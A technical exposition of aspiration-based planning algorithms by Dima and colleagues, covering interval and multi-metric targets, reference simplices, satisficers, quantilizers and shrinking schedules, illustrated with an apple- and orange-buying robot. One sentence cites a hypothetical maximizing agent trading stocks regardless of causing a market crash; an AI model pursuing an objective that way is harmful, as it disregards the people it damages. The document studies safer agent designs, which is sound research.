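The guarantee depends on no action's target being wider than the state's target. Take a robot with the target [2, 3] that mixes staying at home with walking. If it gave walking the whole feasible interval [3, 6], the midpoints would be 0 for home and 4.5 for walking. To average 2.5, the middle of its target, it would walk with probability 2.5 / 4.5 = 5/9. It could then buy two packs every time it got to the market and average 5/9 · 6 ≈ 3.33 apples, which is above its target. Under the rule, walking gets the target [3, 4], so the robot walks with probability 2.5 / 3.5 = 5/7. Any purchases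 within that target then give an average between 5/7 · 3 ≈ 2.14 and 5/7 · 4 ≈ 2.86 apples.

The proof that the expected Total always falls in the original interval needs two facts:

- The action targets average to a subset of E. The weighted sum of E(a₋) and E(a₊) is an interval. Its midpoint is m(E), because of the choice of p. Its width is the weighted average of two widths that are both at most w, so it is at most w. An interval with the same midpoint as E that is no wider than E lies inside E.
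- The next states' targets average to E(a). The calculation for a single number applies to the lower end of E(a) and, with a different λ, to the upper end. Both ends of the weighted sum therefore coincide with those of E(a).

These are the two inclusions that the general scheme requires. All the intervals are feasible, so the general proof does the rest.

The algorithm makes surprisingly little use of the leeway that an interval target allows. The midpoints of the action targets average to the midpoint of E, and the same holds at every later conversion until the episode ends. The expected Total is therefore always exactly the midpoint of the original interval, just as if that midpoint had been the target. The robot with the target [2, 3] gets 2.5 apples on average, like the robot with the target 2.5.

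The interval changes how the planner gets there. After walking, the robot with the interval has the target [3, 4] at the market and buys two packs with probability 1/6, whereas the robot with the single number is already minimizing. A planner could also use the leeway in the probabilities. In the example, any probability of walking between 2/3 and 3/4 keeps the average inside [2, 3]. The version by Dima and colleagues uses this leeway. With one metric, it mixes a freely chosen action with a counteracting action from the other side of the target, and makes the freely chosen action as likely as the target allows. If that action is walking, the robot walks with probability 3/4 instead of 5/7.

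### Satisficers and quantilizers

A planner whose target interval reaches V_max at the starting state begins as a satisficer. Whether it stays one depends on how it derives the next state's interval from the action's interval.

If it moves the two ends separately, as in step 4, it does stay one. The closest interval that fits an action always reaches up to that action's highest value, so λ = 1 for the upper end and the next state's target reaches up to V_max(s′).

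Dima and colleagues carry over only the centre of the interval, by its relative position. They then put an interval of the old width around the new centre, and shrink it if it doesn't fit. Suppose the robot wants at least 2.5 apples, which is the target [2.5, 6], and the draw sends it to the bus, whose target is the whole interval [2, 4]. The centre, 3, lies halfway up that interval, and halfway up the market's interval, [3, 6], is 4.5. Keeping the width of 2 makes the target at the market [3.5, 5.5]. The robot may no longer buy two packs every time, since that would give 6. A planner that began as a satisficer now has an upper limit, because the market's interval is wider than the bus's. Moving the ends separately would have given [3, 6], which still allows two packs every time.

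Dima and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because their planner avoids maximizing in more situations than a satisficer does. But the user didn't ask for the upper limit. It depends on the widths of the intervals along the way, and if these stay the same in an environment, the planner remains a satisficer there. A user who wants an upper limit should include one in the original target.

*Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* calls such an agent a "doubly bounded satisficer". It keeps its expected utility between two bounds. The post finds no general answer to how this agent would behave. In its main example, the agent sees two random numbers between 0 and 1 and may choose either. It could take the larger number if both are above ½ and choose at random otherwise, which gives an average of 25/48.

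In this example, the lowest expected result before the numbers appear is 1/3 and the highest is 2/3. A target e therefore has the relative position λ = 3e − 1 between them, and under aspiration propagation, the agent should take the larger number with probability λ. That probability is 9/16 for a target average of 25/48 and ½ for a target average of ½.

Quantilizers are another relative of the satisficer. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* defines a quantilizer as an agent that picks at random among the actions that rank above a certain quantile of some base distribution. Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilizers in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). The motivation was the same mismatch between objective and intention, illustrated by a maximizer that trades on the stock market regardless of whether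 it causes a crash.

The apple robot has five plans without lotteries: stay at home (0 apples on average), take the bus and buy one pack (2), walk and buy one pack (3), take the bus and buy two packs (4), or walk and buy two packs (6). If the base distribution makes all five equally likely and the quantilizer samples from the top 60 per cent, it chooses each of the last three plans with probability 1/3.

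Dima and colleagues point out that quantilization is not a special case of their algorithm. Quantilization gives every feasible expected Total above a threshold a positive probability, but the shrinking can cut off the top of the range, as it did on the bus. They add that carrying over the whole interval by relative position, which is the separate treatment of the two ends in step 4, can reproduce the behaviour of a quantilizer.

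The interval planner only loosely resembles a quantilizer. A quantilizer that uses the top fraction q never makes a plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so harmful plans that are rare there stay fairly rare. The interval planner has no base distribution and no such bound. A quantilizer also never draws a plan from below its threshold, whereas a target of [3, 6] only constrains the average, so it permits a lottery in which the robot stays at home a quarter of the time and otherwise walks and buys two packs.

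The interval planner takes much less computation than quantilizing over complete policies in the obvious way, which means ranking them all. With two actions in each of 30 states, there are already more than a billion policies to rank. The interval planner makes two backward passes and then checks each available action once per step. But Dima and colleagues note that carrying over the whole target by relative position doesn't work with more than one metric, where the target is no longer an interval with two ends.

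## Which reachable points does the planner use when several quantities are measured?

With one metric, two numbers per state describe everything the planner can reach. With two metrics, the feasible set is a polygon. With more, it is a polytope, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a polygon, which may take a great many corners to describe.

Suppose a robot has to buy apples and oranges. A bus takes it to the north market or the south market, each with probability ½. At the north market it can buy nothing, four apples or four oranges. At the south market it can buy four apples, four oranges, or four of each. Then the day ends. With apples listed first, the feasible set is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) in the north and the triangle with corners (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4) in the south. The feasible set of the bus ride is the weighted sum of these triangles, a hexagon with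 corners (2, 0), (4, 0), (4, 2), (2, 4), (0, 4) and (0, 2).

So two triangles have already produced six corners. With two metrics, the numbers of corners in the next states' sets can add up like this at every step back to the start, and with three or more they can multiply. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008) proved in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that even with two metrics and no cycles, the number of corners can grow faster than any fixed power of the number of states. Their metrics are the probabilities of ending in a red state and in a blue state. They took road networks with two costs per road, whose trade-offs were known to have very many corners, and turned the costs into small chances of jumping to red or blue. With n states, the number of corners grows at least like n^(c · log n) for some positive constant c. This counts only the corners on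 the trade-off curve, where neither probability can rise without the other falling.

### Replacing the polytope with d+1 policies

Dima and colleagues avoid these polytopes by choosing d+1 memoryless policies before the episode starts. These are the reference policies. One backward pass per policy gives its expected future Totals, V_i(s) and Q_i(s, a) for reference policy i. The reference simplices are the convex hulls of these points:

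Simp(s) = hull of V_1(s), …, V_{d+1}(s)

Simp(s, a) = hull of Q_1(s, a), …, Q_{d+1}(s, a)

With two metrics, the planner stores three points for every state and three for every state and action, however complicated the feasible sets are. Every reference simplex lies inside its feasible set, because each of its corners is reached by some policy and feasible sets are convex.

The shopping robot could use these three reference policies:

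| Reference policy | Buys in the north | Buys in the south | Expected Total of the bus ride |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | four apples | four apples | (4, 0) |
| 2 | four oranges | four oranges | (0, 4) |
| 3 | nothing | four oranges | (0, 2) |

The triangle for the bus ride then has the corners (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 2). In the north, the triangle is the whole feasible set. In the south, policies 2 and 3 do the same thing, so the triangle reduces to the segment between (4, 0) and (0, 4).

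### Why the scheme works on simplices alone

The general scheme can use the simplices in place of the feasible sets if two containments hold:

Simp(s, a) ⊆ sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + Simp(s′)]

Simp(s) ⊆ union, over all probabilities p, of the sum over a of p(a) · Simp(s, a)

For the step from an action to the next states, take any target e in Simp(s, a). It is a weighted average of the corners, e = sum over i of w_i · Q_i(s, a). Replacing each Q_i by its Bellman equation and changing the order of the sums gives

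e = sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [f(s, a, s′) + sum over i of w_i · V_i(s′)].

The inner sum is a point in Simp(s′), so it can serve as the next state's target. For example, if the robot's target is (2, 1.5), an average of two apples and one and a half oranges, the weights are ½, ¼ and ¼, because ½ · (4, 0) + ¼ · (0, 4) + ¼ · (0, 2) = (2, 1.5). The same weights give the targets (2, 1) in the north and (2, 2) in the south, which average to (2, 1.5).

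For the step from a state to its actions, let w_i be the weights of the target e in Simp(s). The planner can take action a with probability p(a) = sum over i of w_i · π_i(a | s), where π_i is reference policy i. The target for a is the average of the points Q_i(s, a), weighted in proportion to w_i · π_i(a | s). These targets lie in the actions' simplices, and their average weighted by p(a) is e. In the north, with the target (2, 1), the robot would buy apples half the time, oranges a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise.

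A planner that always split its targets this way would behave exactly as if it had randomly picked one reference policy at the start and followed it to the end. This is like the lottery between maximizing and minimizing, with more policies to draw from. But the calculation is only needed to prove that a valid split exists, and the planner can look for a better one.

The containment is usually strict. In the example, the weighted sum of the two markets' simplices is a quadrilateral with corners (2, 0), (4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 2) and an area of 6, while the triangle for the bus ride has an area of 4. The weighted sum is larger because the planner can use different weights at each market. An earlier sketch from the SatisfIA project, *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook*, equates an action's simplex with the weighted sum, but the two are equal only in special cases.

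### Deterministic policies are enough

The planner can use its simplices only if the target lies inside the simplex at the starting state. For any feasible target, some choice of reference policies makes this true, and these can all be deterministic memoryless policies, which take one fixed action in each state. Dima and colleagues prove that the feasible set of a state is the convex hull of the expected Totals of all such policies.

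1. Memory doesn't add any reachable points. Take any policy with memory that starts in s, and let N(t, a) be the probability that it visits state t and takes action a there. The expected Total depends only on these numbers, since it is the sum of N(t, a) times the average Delta of a in t. Now let a memoryless policy take a in t with probability N(t, a) divided by the sum of N(t, b) over all actions b. Going through the states in order, we find that it visits each state as often as the original policy did and takes each action there as often. So its expected Total is the same.
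2. The feasible set is a polytope, because the planner can build it from the single point 0 at the end of the episode by taking weighted sums and hulls. It is therefore the hull of its corners.
3. For each corner v there is a direction y, a list of d numbers, such that y · v is larger than y · u for every other feasible point u.
4. Making y · V(s) as large as possible is an ordinary planning problem with the single reward y · f. Backward induction solves it by picking one best action in each state, without any randomness. The resulting policy reaches the maximum, and only v does that, so the policy's expected Total is v.

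A feasible target is thus a weighted average of points that deterministic policies reach. If more than d+1 of these points carry weight, weight can shift among them without changing the average until one has none left. Repeating this leaves at most d+1 points, so d+1 deterministic policies can enclose any feasible target.

The fact in step 1 is old. *Total Reward Criteria*, a survey of the theory, credits Derman and Strauch with showing that, from a given initial state, a randomized policy that depends only on the current state and the time can replace any other policy. In more general models, this can fail if the policy also ignores the time, and *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) gives examples. The argument above shows that this problem does not arise in a finite process without cycles.

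The corner structure also holds outside the acyclic setting. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves it for discounted returns, and *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar structure for long-run average costs. Both papers cover the best trade-offs, which lie on the boundary of the polytope, but a planner with an aspiration will often aim for a point well inside it.

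### Finding policies that surround the target

There are too many deterministic policies to try them all. In the project's earlier sketch, the planner fixes d+1 directions in advance, spread around the origin, and computes the policy that gets furthest in each. The simplex formed by the points these policies reach may not contain the target. For example, no triangle inside the shopping robot's hexagon covers more than half of the hexagon's area.

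Dima and colleagues aim the search at the target instead. They first pick a feasible point x in the aspiration set and a random direction y_1. Then, for k = 1, 2 and so on, the search goes as follows:

1. It computes a deterministic policy by backward induction. In each state s, it forms the difference z(s, a) = Q(s, a) − ℓ(s) / (ρ(s) + ℓ(s)) · x for every action, where ρ(s) is the smallest number of steps from the start to s and ℓ(s) the largest number of steps still to come. The fraction is roughly the share of the target that belongs to the rest of the episode. The policy takes the action whose z makes the smallest angle with y_k.
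2. It records the policy's expected Total from the start as v_k.
3. Once there are at least d+1 such points, a linear program (a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly) tests whether x lies in their hull. If so, the solution names d+1 of them that enclose x, and the search stops.
4. Otherwise, it takes the arrows of length 1 that point from v_1, …, v_k towards x and uses their average as the next direction, y_{k+1}. This points away from the side where the search has already found policies.

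If the shopping robot's target is x = (2, 1.5) and the random direction is (1, 0), towards more apples, the search picks four apples at both markets, so v_1 = (4, 0). The unit arrow from v_1 to the target is (−0.8, 0.6). In that direction the search picks four oranges at both markets, so v_2 = (0, 4). The unit arrows from v_1 and v_2 to the target average to a short arrow towards less of both fruits. In that direction the search picks nothing in the north and, by a narrow margin, oranges in the south, so v_3 = (0, 2). These three points enclose the target, and their policies are the ones in the table above.

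Dima and colleagues argue that, for a feasible x, this choice of directions prevents the search from finding the same point twice in a row, but they could not prove any bound on the number of trials. They tested the search on random environments shaped like binary trees, with 10 steps, two actions in each state and two possible next states for each action, which makes 4^10, or about a million, terminal states. The transition probabilities were random, and the Deltas were random numbers between 0 and 1 in each metric. The target was 5 in every metric. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of metrics d from 1 to 8, and the average number of trials was always below 2d+1. They chose two actions per state to make the task hard, because with so few options a policy's result often points well away from the intended direction.

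The benchmark of 2d+1 is the average for a search that doesn't aim at all. Suppose each new point lies in a completely random direction from x. The search has to go on as long as all the points lie on one side of some line through x (or plane, with three metrics). By a theorem that J. G. Wendel published in 1962, the probability that this is still so after k points is

2^(1−k) · [C(k−1, 0) + C(k−1, 1) + … + C(k−1, d−1)],

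where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m. This is also the probability that k−1 tosses of a fair coin produce fewer than d heads. The number of trials therefore behaves like one plus the number of tosses needed for d heads, and d heads take 2d tosses on average. With one metric it is easy to see directly. After the first point, each further one has an even chance of falling on the other side of x, so the search needs two more on average and three in total.

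With 8 metrics, staying below this benchmark means averaging fewer than 17 trials, where the minimum is 9. Dima and colleagues conjecture that the average also grows in proportion to d in other well-behaved random environments. The test's choice of target made the search easier. Ten steps with an average Delta of ½ add up to 5, so the target was what a planner acting at random would get on average, and such a point usually lies deep inside the feasible set. Fewer policies lie on the far side of a target near the edge, so the search may take much longer to find one. A slow search uses more computing time but doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the planner doesn't start until the linear program has confirmed that the simplex contains x.

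### What the planner gives up

The planner treats everything outside its simplices as unreachable. With the three reference policies in the table, the robot would reject a target of three apples and no oranges, although it could meet that target by always buying apples in the south and buying them half the time in the north. It also never considers buying four of each in the south. If the aspiration is a set, the planner keeps only the part inside the starting simplex.

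This loss grows with the number of metrics. With one metric there need not be any loss, since the minimizing and maximizing policies cover the whole interval. With two metrics, if the feasible set is a disc, a triangle covers at most 41 per cent of it. With three, if the feasible set is a ball, a tetrahedron covers at most 12 per cent. The search makes sure that x is inside the simplex, but it doesn't try to make the simplex large.

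The choice of units can affect which reachable points the planner loses, because the search compares angles, which change when one metric is stretched relative to another. Suppose the robot counts oranges in pairs. The first two trials go as before, but in the third the narrow margin in the south reverses, and the search picks apples there. The third corner is now (2, 0) in the old units, and the robot can accept the target of three apples and no oranges that it rejected before. Dima and colleagues note that rescaling or shifting the metrics doesn't affect the rest of the method, apart from certain safety criteria such as the variance of the Total. A user who measures money in cents instead of euros may therefore get a planner that can accept different targets, and there is no obviously right scale for comparing euros with oranges.

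The reference policies may also be extreme. Each corner of the feasible set belongs to a policy that maximizes some weighted sum of the metrics, and the search does not favor moderate policies. All three of the robot's reference policies sit at corners of the hexagon. If the planner's target reaches such a corner, the planner has to maximize the corresponding weighted sum from then on, just as it does with one metric when the target reaches an end of the interval.

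The more moderate reference policies that *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* suggests for one metric also work with several, since the proofs of the two containments hold for any memoryless policies, including random ones. For example, the robot could follow each of its reference policies three quarters of the time and otherwise pick one of the market's three options at random. This moves the corners towards (2, 2), and they become (3.5, 0.5), (0.5, 3.5) and (0.5, 2). The triangle still contains (2, 1.5), but its area falls from 4 to 2.25. If the robot picks at random more than half the time, the target falls outside the triangle. More moderate policies therefore cover fewer targets, and the target limits how moderate they can be. They are also moderate only in the measured quantities, since a policy with a middling expected Total can still be a lottery between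 extremes.

### When the corners coincide

To convert an action's target into targets for the next states, Dima and colleagues assume that every reference simplex has full dimension, so with two metrics it is a proper triangle. They argue that this is almost certain if there are enough actions with enough possible consequences. But this assumption always fails at the end of the episode. The expected future Total is 0 in a terminal state, so once the planner has chosen its last action, the expected Total is that action's average Delta under every reference policy. All d+1 corners are then the same point. Corners can also coincide earlier, as in the south market.

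The tracing map sends each corner of an action's simplex to the matching corner of a next state's simplex. If the action's simplex has collapsed, a point in it has more than one set of weights on the corners, so the map may not send it to a single point. With one metric, this happens when an interval is a single point, and the planner sets λ to ½ by convention.

For targets that are single points, any convention will do. The planner picks some weights w_i for which the average of the points Q_i(s, a) is e, and gives each next state the target

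e(s′) = sum over i of w_i · V_i(s′).

The calculation that proved the containment for actions also shows that these targets are consistent, because it requires only that the weights be the same for every next state, not that they be unique. At the last step, all the targets are 0, as they should be.

The weights must be the same for every next state. Suppose there is one metric, and an action leads with equal probability to a left or a right state. One reference policy gets 4 on the left and 0 on the right, and the other gets 0 on the left and 4 on the right. Both average 2, so the action's interval is the single point 2. Putting all the weight on one policy gives the targets 4 and 0, and equal weights give 2 and 2, so both choices average to 2. But Dima and colleagues save time by computing a next state's target only after the planner has seen which state follows. If a program chose the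 weights then, and favoured whichever policy does better in that state, the target would be 4 on both sides, and the planner would get an average of 4 instead of the 2 it aimed for.

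## How does the planner choose an action and give it a target set?

The reference simplices determine which targets the planner may assign, but a state-aspiration can still be split in many valid ways. With one metric, the planner picks an action on each side of its target and mixes the two. With several metrics, Dima and colleagues have the planner pick one action towards each of the d+1 corners of the state's simplex. It also picks one more action by any method and gives this free candidate as much probability as the target allows. The earlier sketch in *[Aspiration-based designs] Outlook* mixes only the actions towards the corners.

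### The procedure

Suppose the planner is in state s with a state-aspiration E, a convex set with finitely many corners that lies inside Simp(s). Let x be the average of E's corners, and let E′, the shape of E, be E shifted so that x lands on 0.

1. For each corner V_i(s) of the state's simplex, the planner takes the straight segment from x to that corner. It lists every action whose own simplex, Simp(s, a), meets the segment.
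2. It picks a free candidate a_0 from all actions, and a directional candidate a_i from the list for each corner i. The designer decides how it picks, and the rule may involve chance or safety scores.
3. It gives each candidate a target set E_i = x + ℓ_i · y_i + r_i · E′, which is a copy of E scaled by r_i and shifted in the direction y_i. For a directional candidate, y_i = V_i(s) − x, so the copy moves towards the corner. For the free candidate, the copy moves towards the average of the corners of Simp(s, a_0). The planner first makes the scale r_i as large as it can, up to a limit r_max(s) of at most 1, such that the copy fits into the candidate's simplex for some ℓ_i of at least 0. It then chooses the smallest ℓ_i at which a copy of that scale fits.
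4. It solves a linear program for the probabilities p_0, …, p_{d+1}. They must add up to 1, and the weighted sum of the sets E_i must be a subset of E. Among all such probabilities, the program finds those with the largest p_0.
5. It draws one candidate with these probabilities and stores that candidate's target set.

In the shopping example, the robot had the target (2, 1) at the north market, where it can buy four apples, four oranges or nothing. The segment from (2, 1) to the corner (4, 0) meets only the simplex of buying apples, which is the single point (4, 0). The lists for the other two corners contain only buying oranges and only buying nothing, respectively. Only one mixture of these three points averages to (2, 1), so the robot again buys apples half the time, whichever action it picks as the free candidate. If the market also sold a mixed bag with two of each fruit, the robot could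 pick that as its free candidate. It would then buy the bag with probability ½, apples with probability ¼ and nothing with probability ¼.

No list is empty if the reference policies are deterministic. Reference policy i always takes some particular action b in s, so V_i(s) equals Q_i(s, b), which is a corner of Simp(s, b). The segment ends at that corner, so b is on the list.

This argument fails for the more moderate reference policies that mix actions at random. With one metric, for example, the lower reference policy that buys two packs a quarter of the time puts the market's lower corner at 3.75. If the target is 4.5, the list for that corner is empty, because neither one pack (3 apples) nor two packs (6 apples) lies between 3.75 and 4.5. The one-metric algorithm avoids this by accepting any action below the target as an under-achiever. A planner with several metrics and random reference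 policies needs a fallback, such as mixing actions in the same proportions as the reference policies, which always gives a valid split.

### Why the linear program always has a solution

The proof ignores the free candidate and shows that the directional candidates can always meet the constraint on their own.

1. Since E lies in Simp(s), so does x. There are therefore weights w_i, none negative and adding up to 1, such that the sum over i of w_i · (V_i(s) − x) is 0.
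2. Let z_i = ℓ_i · (V_i(s) − x) be the shift of directional candidate i. If some ℓ_i is 0, that candidate's set lies inside E without any shift, and the planner can simply take it with probability 1. Otherwise, let p_0 = 0 and make each p_i proportional to w_i / ℓ_i. The sum of p_i · z_i is then 0.
3. A copy with a scale of at most 1 lies inside the full-size copy with the same centre, so E_i ⊆ E + z_i.
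4. It follows that

sum over i of p_i · E_i ⊆ sum over i of p_i · (E + z_i) = E + sum over i of p_i · z_i = E.

The first equality holds because E is convex.

So the linear program always has at least one admissible set of probabilities, and the free candidate can be any action.

The free candidate can usually have a positive probability because the directional candidates can balance it. Their targets lie on the lines from x to the corners of the simplex, and the corners surround x, so the targets do too. Whichever way the free candidate shifts the average, the opposite direction lies between some of these lines, and a mixture of the candidates on them shifts the average back. Let z_0 be the free candidate's shift, and write −z_0 as c_1 · z_1 + … + c_{d+1} · z_{d+1}, where z_1, …, z_{d+1} are the other candidates' shifts and the coefficients are nonnegative with the smallest possible sum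 c. If all the target sets are as large as E, the free candidate gets probability 1 / (1 + c). A free candidate that can take over the whole state-aspiration needs no shift, so c is 0 and the planner chooses it with probability 1.

The free candidate may get no probability in two cases. The first is when x lies on the edge of the simplex and the free candidate pulls the average inwards, because no directional candidate then pulls outwards. The second, which is more common, is when a directional candidate needs no shift, so it can't pull the average anywhere or serve as a counterweight. For example, the apple robot with a target of 2.5 gives walking a target of 3. It walks with probability 5/6 if the counterweight is staying at home, but never if it is the bus. A designer who wants the free candidate to get some probability could leave actions that need no shift off a list whenever the list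 contains others.

### An example with apples and oranges

Suppose the shopping robot has a longer trip, and its reference triangle has corners at (0, 0), (8, 0) and (0, 8). The robot's target is the single point (2, 2), meaning two apples and two oranges. No candidate can meet this target alone. The free candidate's target is (3, 3). The directional candidates' targets are (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5), each halfway between (2, 2) and a corner.

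We can solve the linear program by counting pieces of fruit. The robot needs four on average. The targets (3, 3), (5, 1) and (1, 5) each contain six pieces and (1, 1) contains two, so (1, 1) must have probability ½. The program favours the free candidate, (3, 3), so it gets the remaining half. The result is ½ · (3, 3) + ½ · (1, 1) = (2, 2), and the robot doesn't use the other two directional candidates, (5, 1) and (1, 5). Without a free candidate, it would have to mix (1, 1), (5, 1) and (1, 5) with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼.

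The further the free candidate's target is from the state's target, the less often the planner can choose it. If the free candidate were (5, 5) instead of (3, 3), the planner would choose it with probability ¼ and (1, 1) with probability ¾.

### Smaller sets buy freedom now

The robot's target is now a square centred on (2, 2) with a half-width of 0.8, so the expected numbers of apples and oranges may each lie between 1.2 and 2.8. The candidates' targets also become squares, with the same centres as before.

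If all these squares have half-width h, so does any weighted average of them. When the free candidate has probability p_0 and (1, 1) has the rest, the average square is centred on 1 + 2p_0 in both coordinates. Its upper edges are at 1 + 2p_0 + h, which must not exceed 2.8. The largest possible p_0 is therefore (1.8 − h) / 2:

| Half-width of the action squares | Probability of the free candidate | Centre of the average square |
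|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (full size) | 0.5 | (2, 2) |
| 0.4 (half size) | 0.7 | (2.4, 2.4) |
| 0 (single points) | 0.9 | (2.8, 2.8) |

The other two directional candidates can't improve on this, for the same reason as before. With half-size squares, for example, the average centre may contain at most 4.8 pieces of fruit, so (1, 1) needs a probability of at least 0.3.

With full-size squares, the average has to match the state's target exactly, as if the target were a point. Half-size squares leave a margin of 0.4 on every side, which the linear program uses to favour the free candidate. More generally, for any convex shape E′, if the average scale of the sets is ρ, the average shift has to lie in E′ scaled by 1 − ρ.

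The last column of the table shows that, as a side effect, the expected Total moves away from the middle of the target and towards what the free candidate contributes. The one-metric algorithm that matches midpoints always produces the middle of the user's interval, but here the user has to accept any point in the target, including one at the edge.

In practice the centres would also move, because a smaller copy often fits into a simplex after a shorter shift. If halving the squares moved the centres from (3, 3) and (1, 1) to (2.6, 2.6) and (1.4, 1.4), the free candidate would get probability 5/6 instead of 0.7.

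The preference for large copies in step 3 can make the planner randomize even when one action could meet the target alone. Suppose the target with one metric is [2, 3], the free candidate's interval is [2.5, 6], and the only counterweight is staying at home with a target of 0. The nearest full-width copy that fits is [2.5, 3.5], which extends above the target, so the free candidate gets a probability of 6/7. If r_max is ½, the copy is [2.5, 3], which lies inside the target, so the planner takes the free candidate with certainty.

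### What smaller sets cost later

A target set never gets larger when the planner converts it from states to actions or from actions to next states, so if the planner narrows the set for an action, it cannot widen it again during that episode.

Suppose every later step in the fruit example has the same layout, with the free candidate one unit too high in both metrics and a counterweight one unit too low. At each step, the free candidate has probability ½ plus half of what the planner cuts from the half-width at that step. The cuts can total at most 0.8, so the extra probability over the whole episode can't exceed 0.4. If the planner cuts everything at the first step, the free candidate's probabilities are 0.9, ½, ½ and so on. If it halves the width at the first step and cuts the rest at the second, they are 0.7, 0.7, ½, ½.

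So the planner needs a rule for spending its width, and this is the purpose of the limit r_max(s) in step 3. Dima and colleagues suggest the schedule

r_max(s) = (1 − 1/T(s))^(1/d),

where T(s) is the number of time steps that remain in state s. Scaling a d-dimensional set by r multiplies its volume by r^d, so the schedule multiplies the volume by 1 − 1/T(s) at each step. With ten steps to go, the factors are 9/10, 8/9, 7/8 and so on down to ½ and 0. After k steps, the set has (10 − k)/10 of its original volume. The volume falls by the same amount each time and reaches zero at the end, where the only feasible target is a point anyway. The schedule is only an upper limit, and a set shrinks faster if a candidate's simplex has no room for it.

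The target shrinks evenly in volume but not in width. In the fruit example with ten steps, the half-width falls from 0.8 to 0.76 at the first step and from 0.25 to 0 at the last, and the free candidate's probability rises from 0.52 at the beginning to 0.63 at the end. To keep that probability at 0.54 throughout, the planner would have to cut the width evenly, with r_max(s) = 1 − 1/T(s). The two schedules are the same for one metric and differ more as metrics are added. With eight metrics and ten steps, the volume schedule still leaves three quarters of the original width before the last step, so most of the narrowing happens in that step.

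### A run on a small grid

Dima and colleagues illustrate the schedule with a video of one episode. The planner starts in the middle of a 5-by-5 grid. In each of ten time steps, it can move up, down, left or right, or stay. Every cell has two random numbers, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the planner receives the numbers of the cell it arrives in as its Delta. The initial aspiration is a square, and the planner uses the volume schedule for two metrics.

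The video adds the Deltas received so far to every target, so that targets from different steps can be compared. The squares shrink smoothly to a point inside the original square. That point is the Total that the planner actually received.

The guarantee covers only the expected Total, so this episode turned out better than guaranteed. This may be partly because small copies need only short shifts. When the chosen action can hold the shrunken set without any shift, the new target lies inside the old one, and if this happens at every step, the Total is sure to end up in the original square. But the run doesn't show how often it happens. Dima and colleagues report one episode with one schedule, and no comparison run in which the sets keep their size for as long as possible. They also don't mention any randomness in the moves. If there were none, the only randomness in the run came from the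 planner's own draws, and the planner never had to prepare different targets for different outcomes of the same action.

### How long a step takes

Once the planner has the expected Totals of its reference policies, the time it needs per step doesn't depend on the number of states. Let |A| be the number of actions, k_v the number of corners of E, and k_c the number of its flat faces. Dima and colleagues show that choosing an action takes time of at most the order of

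[k_v^1.5 · d^2.5 · |A| + (k_v · k_c)^1.5 · d] · L,

where L reflects the numerical precision of the linear programs. The first term covers checking every action against every segment and fitting copies of E into simplices, and the second covers the program for the probabilities. If E is itself a simplex, it has d+1 corners and d+1 faces, and the bound becomes d^4 · |A| · L. Doubling the number of actions then doubles the bound, and doubling the number of metrics multiplies it by 16.

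The bound is much worse for boxes, which are a natural way to write down targets such as "between 1.2 and 2.8 of each fruit" or a separate limit on each of several probabilities. A box has 2^d corners, so with ten metrics it has 1,024, compared with 11 for a simplex. The extra work comes from checking every corner, which the planner can avoid. For any face of an action's simplex, the signs of the face's coefficients determine which corner of the box sticks out furthest, so the planner needs to check only that one. A user can also replace the box with a simplex inside it, but this makes the target smaller.

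The number of corners matters even more in a variant that clips sets instead of shrinking them. The planner shifts the full-size copy into the candidate's simplex and cuts off whatever sticks out. If the simplex is long and thin, a shrunken copy must be small in every direction, whereas a clipped copy keeps its length. The proof that the linear program has a solution still works, because a clipped copy also lies inside E + z_i. But each cut can add up to d+1 new faces to the target set, and the number of corners can grow very quickly over many steps. Dima and colleagues therefore expect clipping to be slower, though they haven't analysed its running time.

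### Computing the whole action distribution

The procedure produces one action and the probabilities for one set of candidates. It doesn't produce the probability of every action in the state, because the candidates result from random picks. Some criteria a planner might use to pick candidates depend on the probabilities of all the actions. For example, to estimate how much the Total will vary after an action, the planner has to know how it will behave in the states that follow.

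The direct way to get the full distribution is to solve the linear program for every possible combination of candidates. With five actions and two metrics, there are four candidates to pick and up to 5^4 = 625 combinations. Dima and colleagues give a variant that needs only one linear program:

1. For the free role and for each corner, the planner writes down the probability q_i(a) with which it would pick each action a on the list.
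2. It computes a target set for every action in every role, by shifting and shrinking as before.
3. For each role, it averages these sets, weighted by q_i(a).
4. It solves the linear program once, with the d+2 average sets in place of the candidates' sets.
5. It takes action a in role i with probability p_i · q_i(a), and stores the target set that belongs to that action and role.

The same action can be on the lists for two corners, with a different target set for each, so its total probability is the sum of its probabilities for each corner. The existence proof still works because the average shift for corner i still points from x towards V_i(s). The running time still grows linearly with the number of actions.

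Both versions meet the target, but they can choose actions with different probabilities. Suppose the apple robot has a target of 2.5, always picks walking as its free candidate, and picks staying at home or the bus with equal probability as the candidate on the lower side. In the original version, it walks with probability ½ · 5/6 = 5/12, takes the bus with probability ½ and stays at home with probability 1/12. In the variant, the two lower targets of 0 and 2.5 average to 1.25, so the program picks the free candidate with probability (2.5 − 1.25) / (3 − 1.25) = 5/7. The robot therefore walks with probability 5/7 and does each of the other things with probability 1/7. It walks more often in the variant because the average of the lower targets is below 2.5 and has to be balanced by walking, whereas in the original the bus meets the target alone whenever it is picked.

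A forecast made with the variant is therefore correct only for a planner that also acts by the variant. The planner must also repeat the computation for every state and target set that could come up later. It can reach the same state with different targets by different routes, so the number of cases can multiply with every step it looks ahead.

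## How is an action's target set divided among its possible outcomes?

After the planner chooses an action and stores its target set, chance determines the next state, and the planner can choose only the targets of the possible next states. With one metric, it places each next state's target at the same relative position in that state's interval as the action's target had in the action's interval. With several metrics, it uses the corners of the reference simplices instead of the two ends of each interval.

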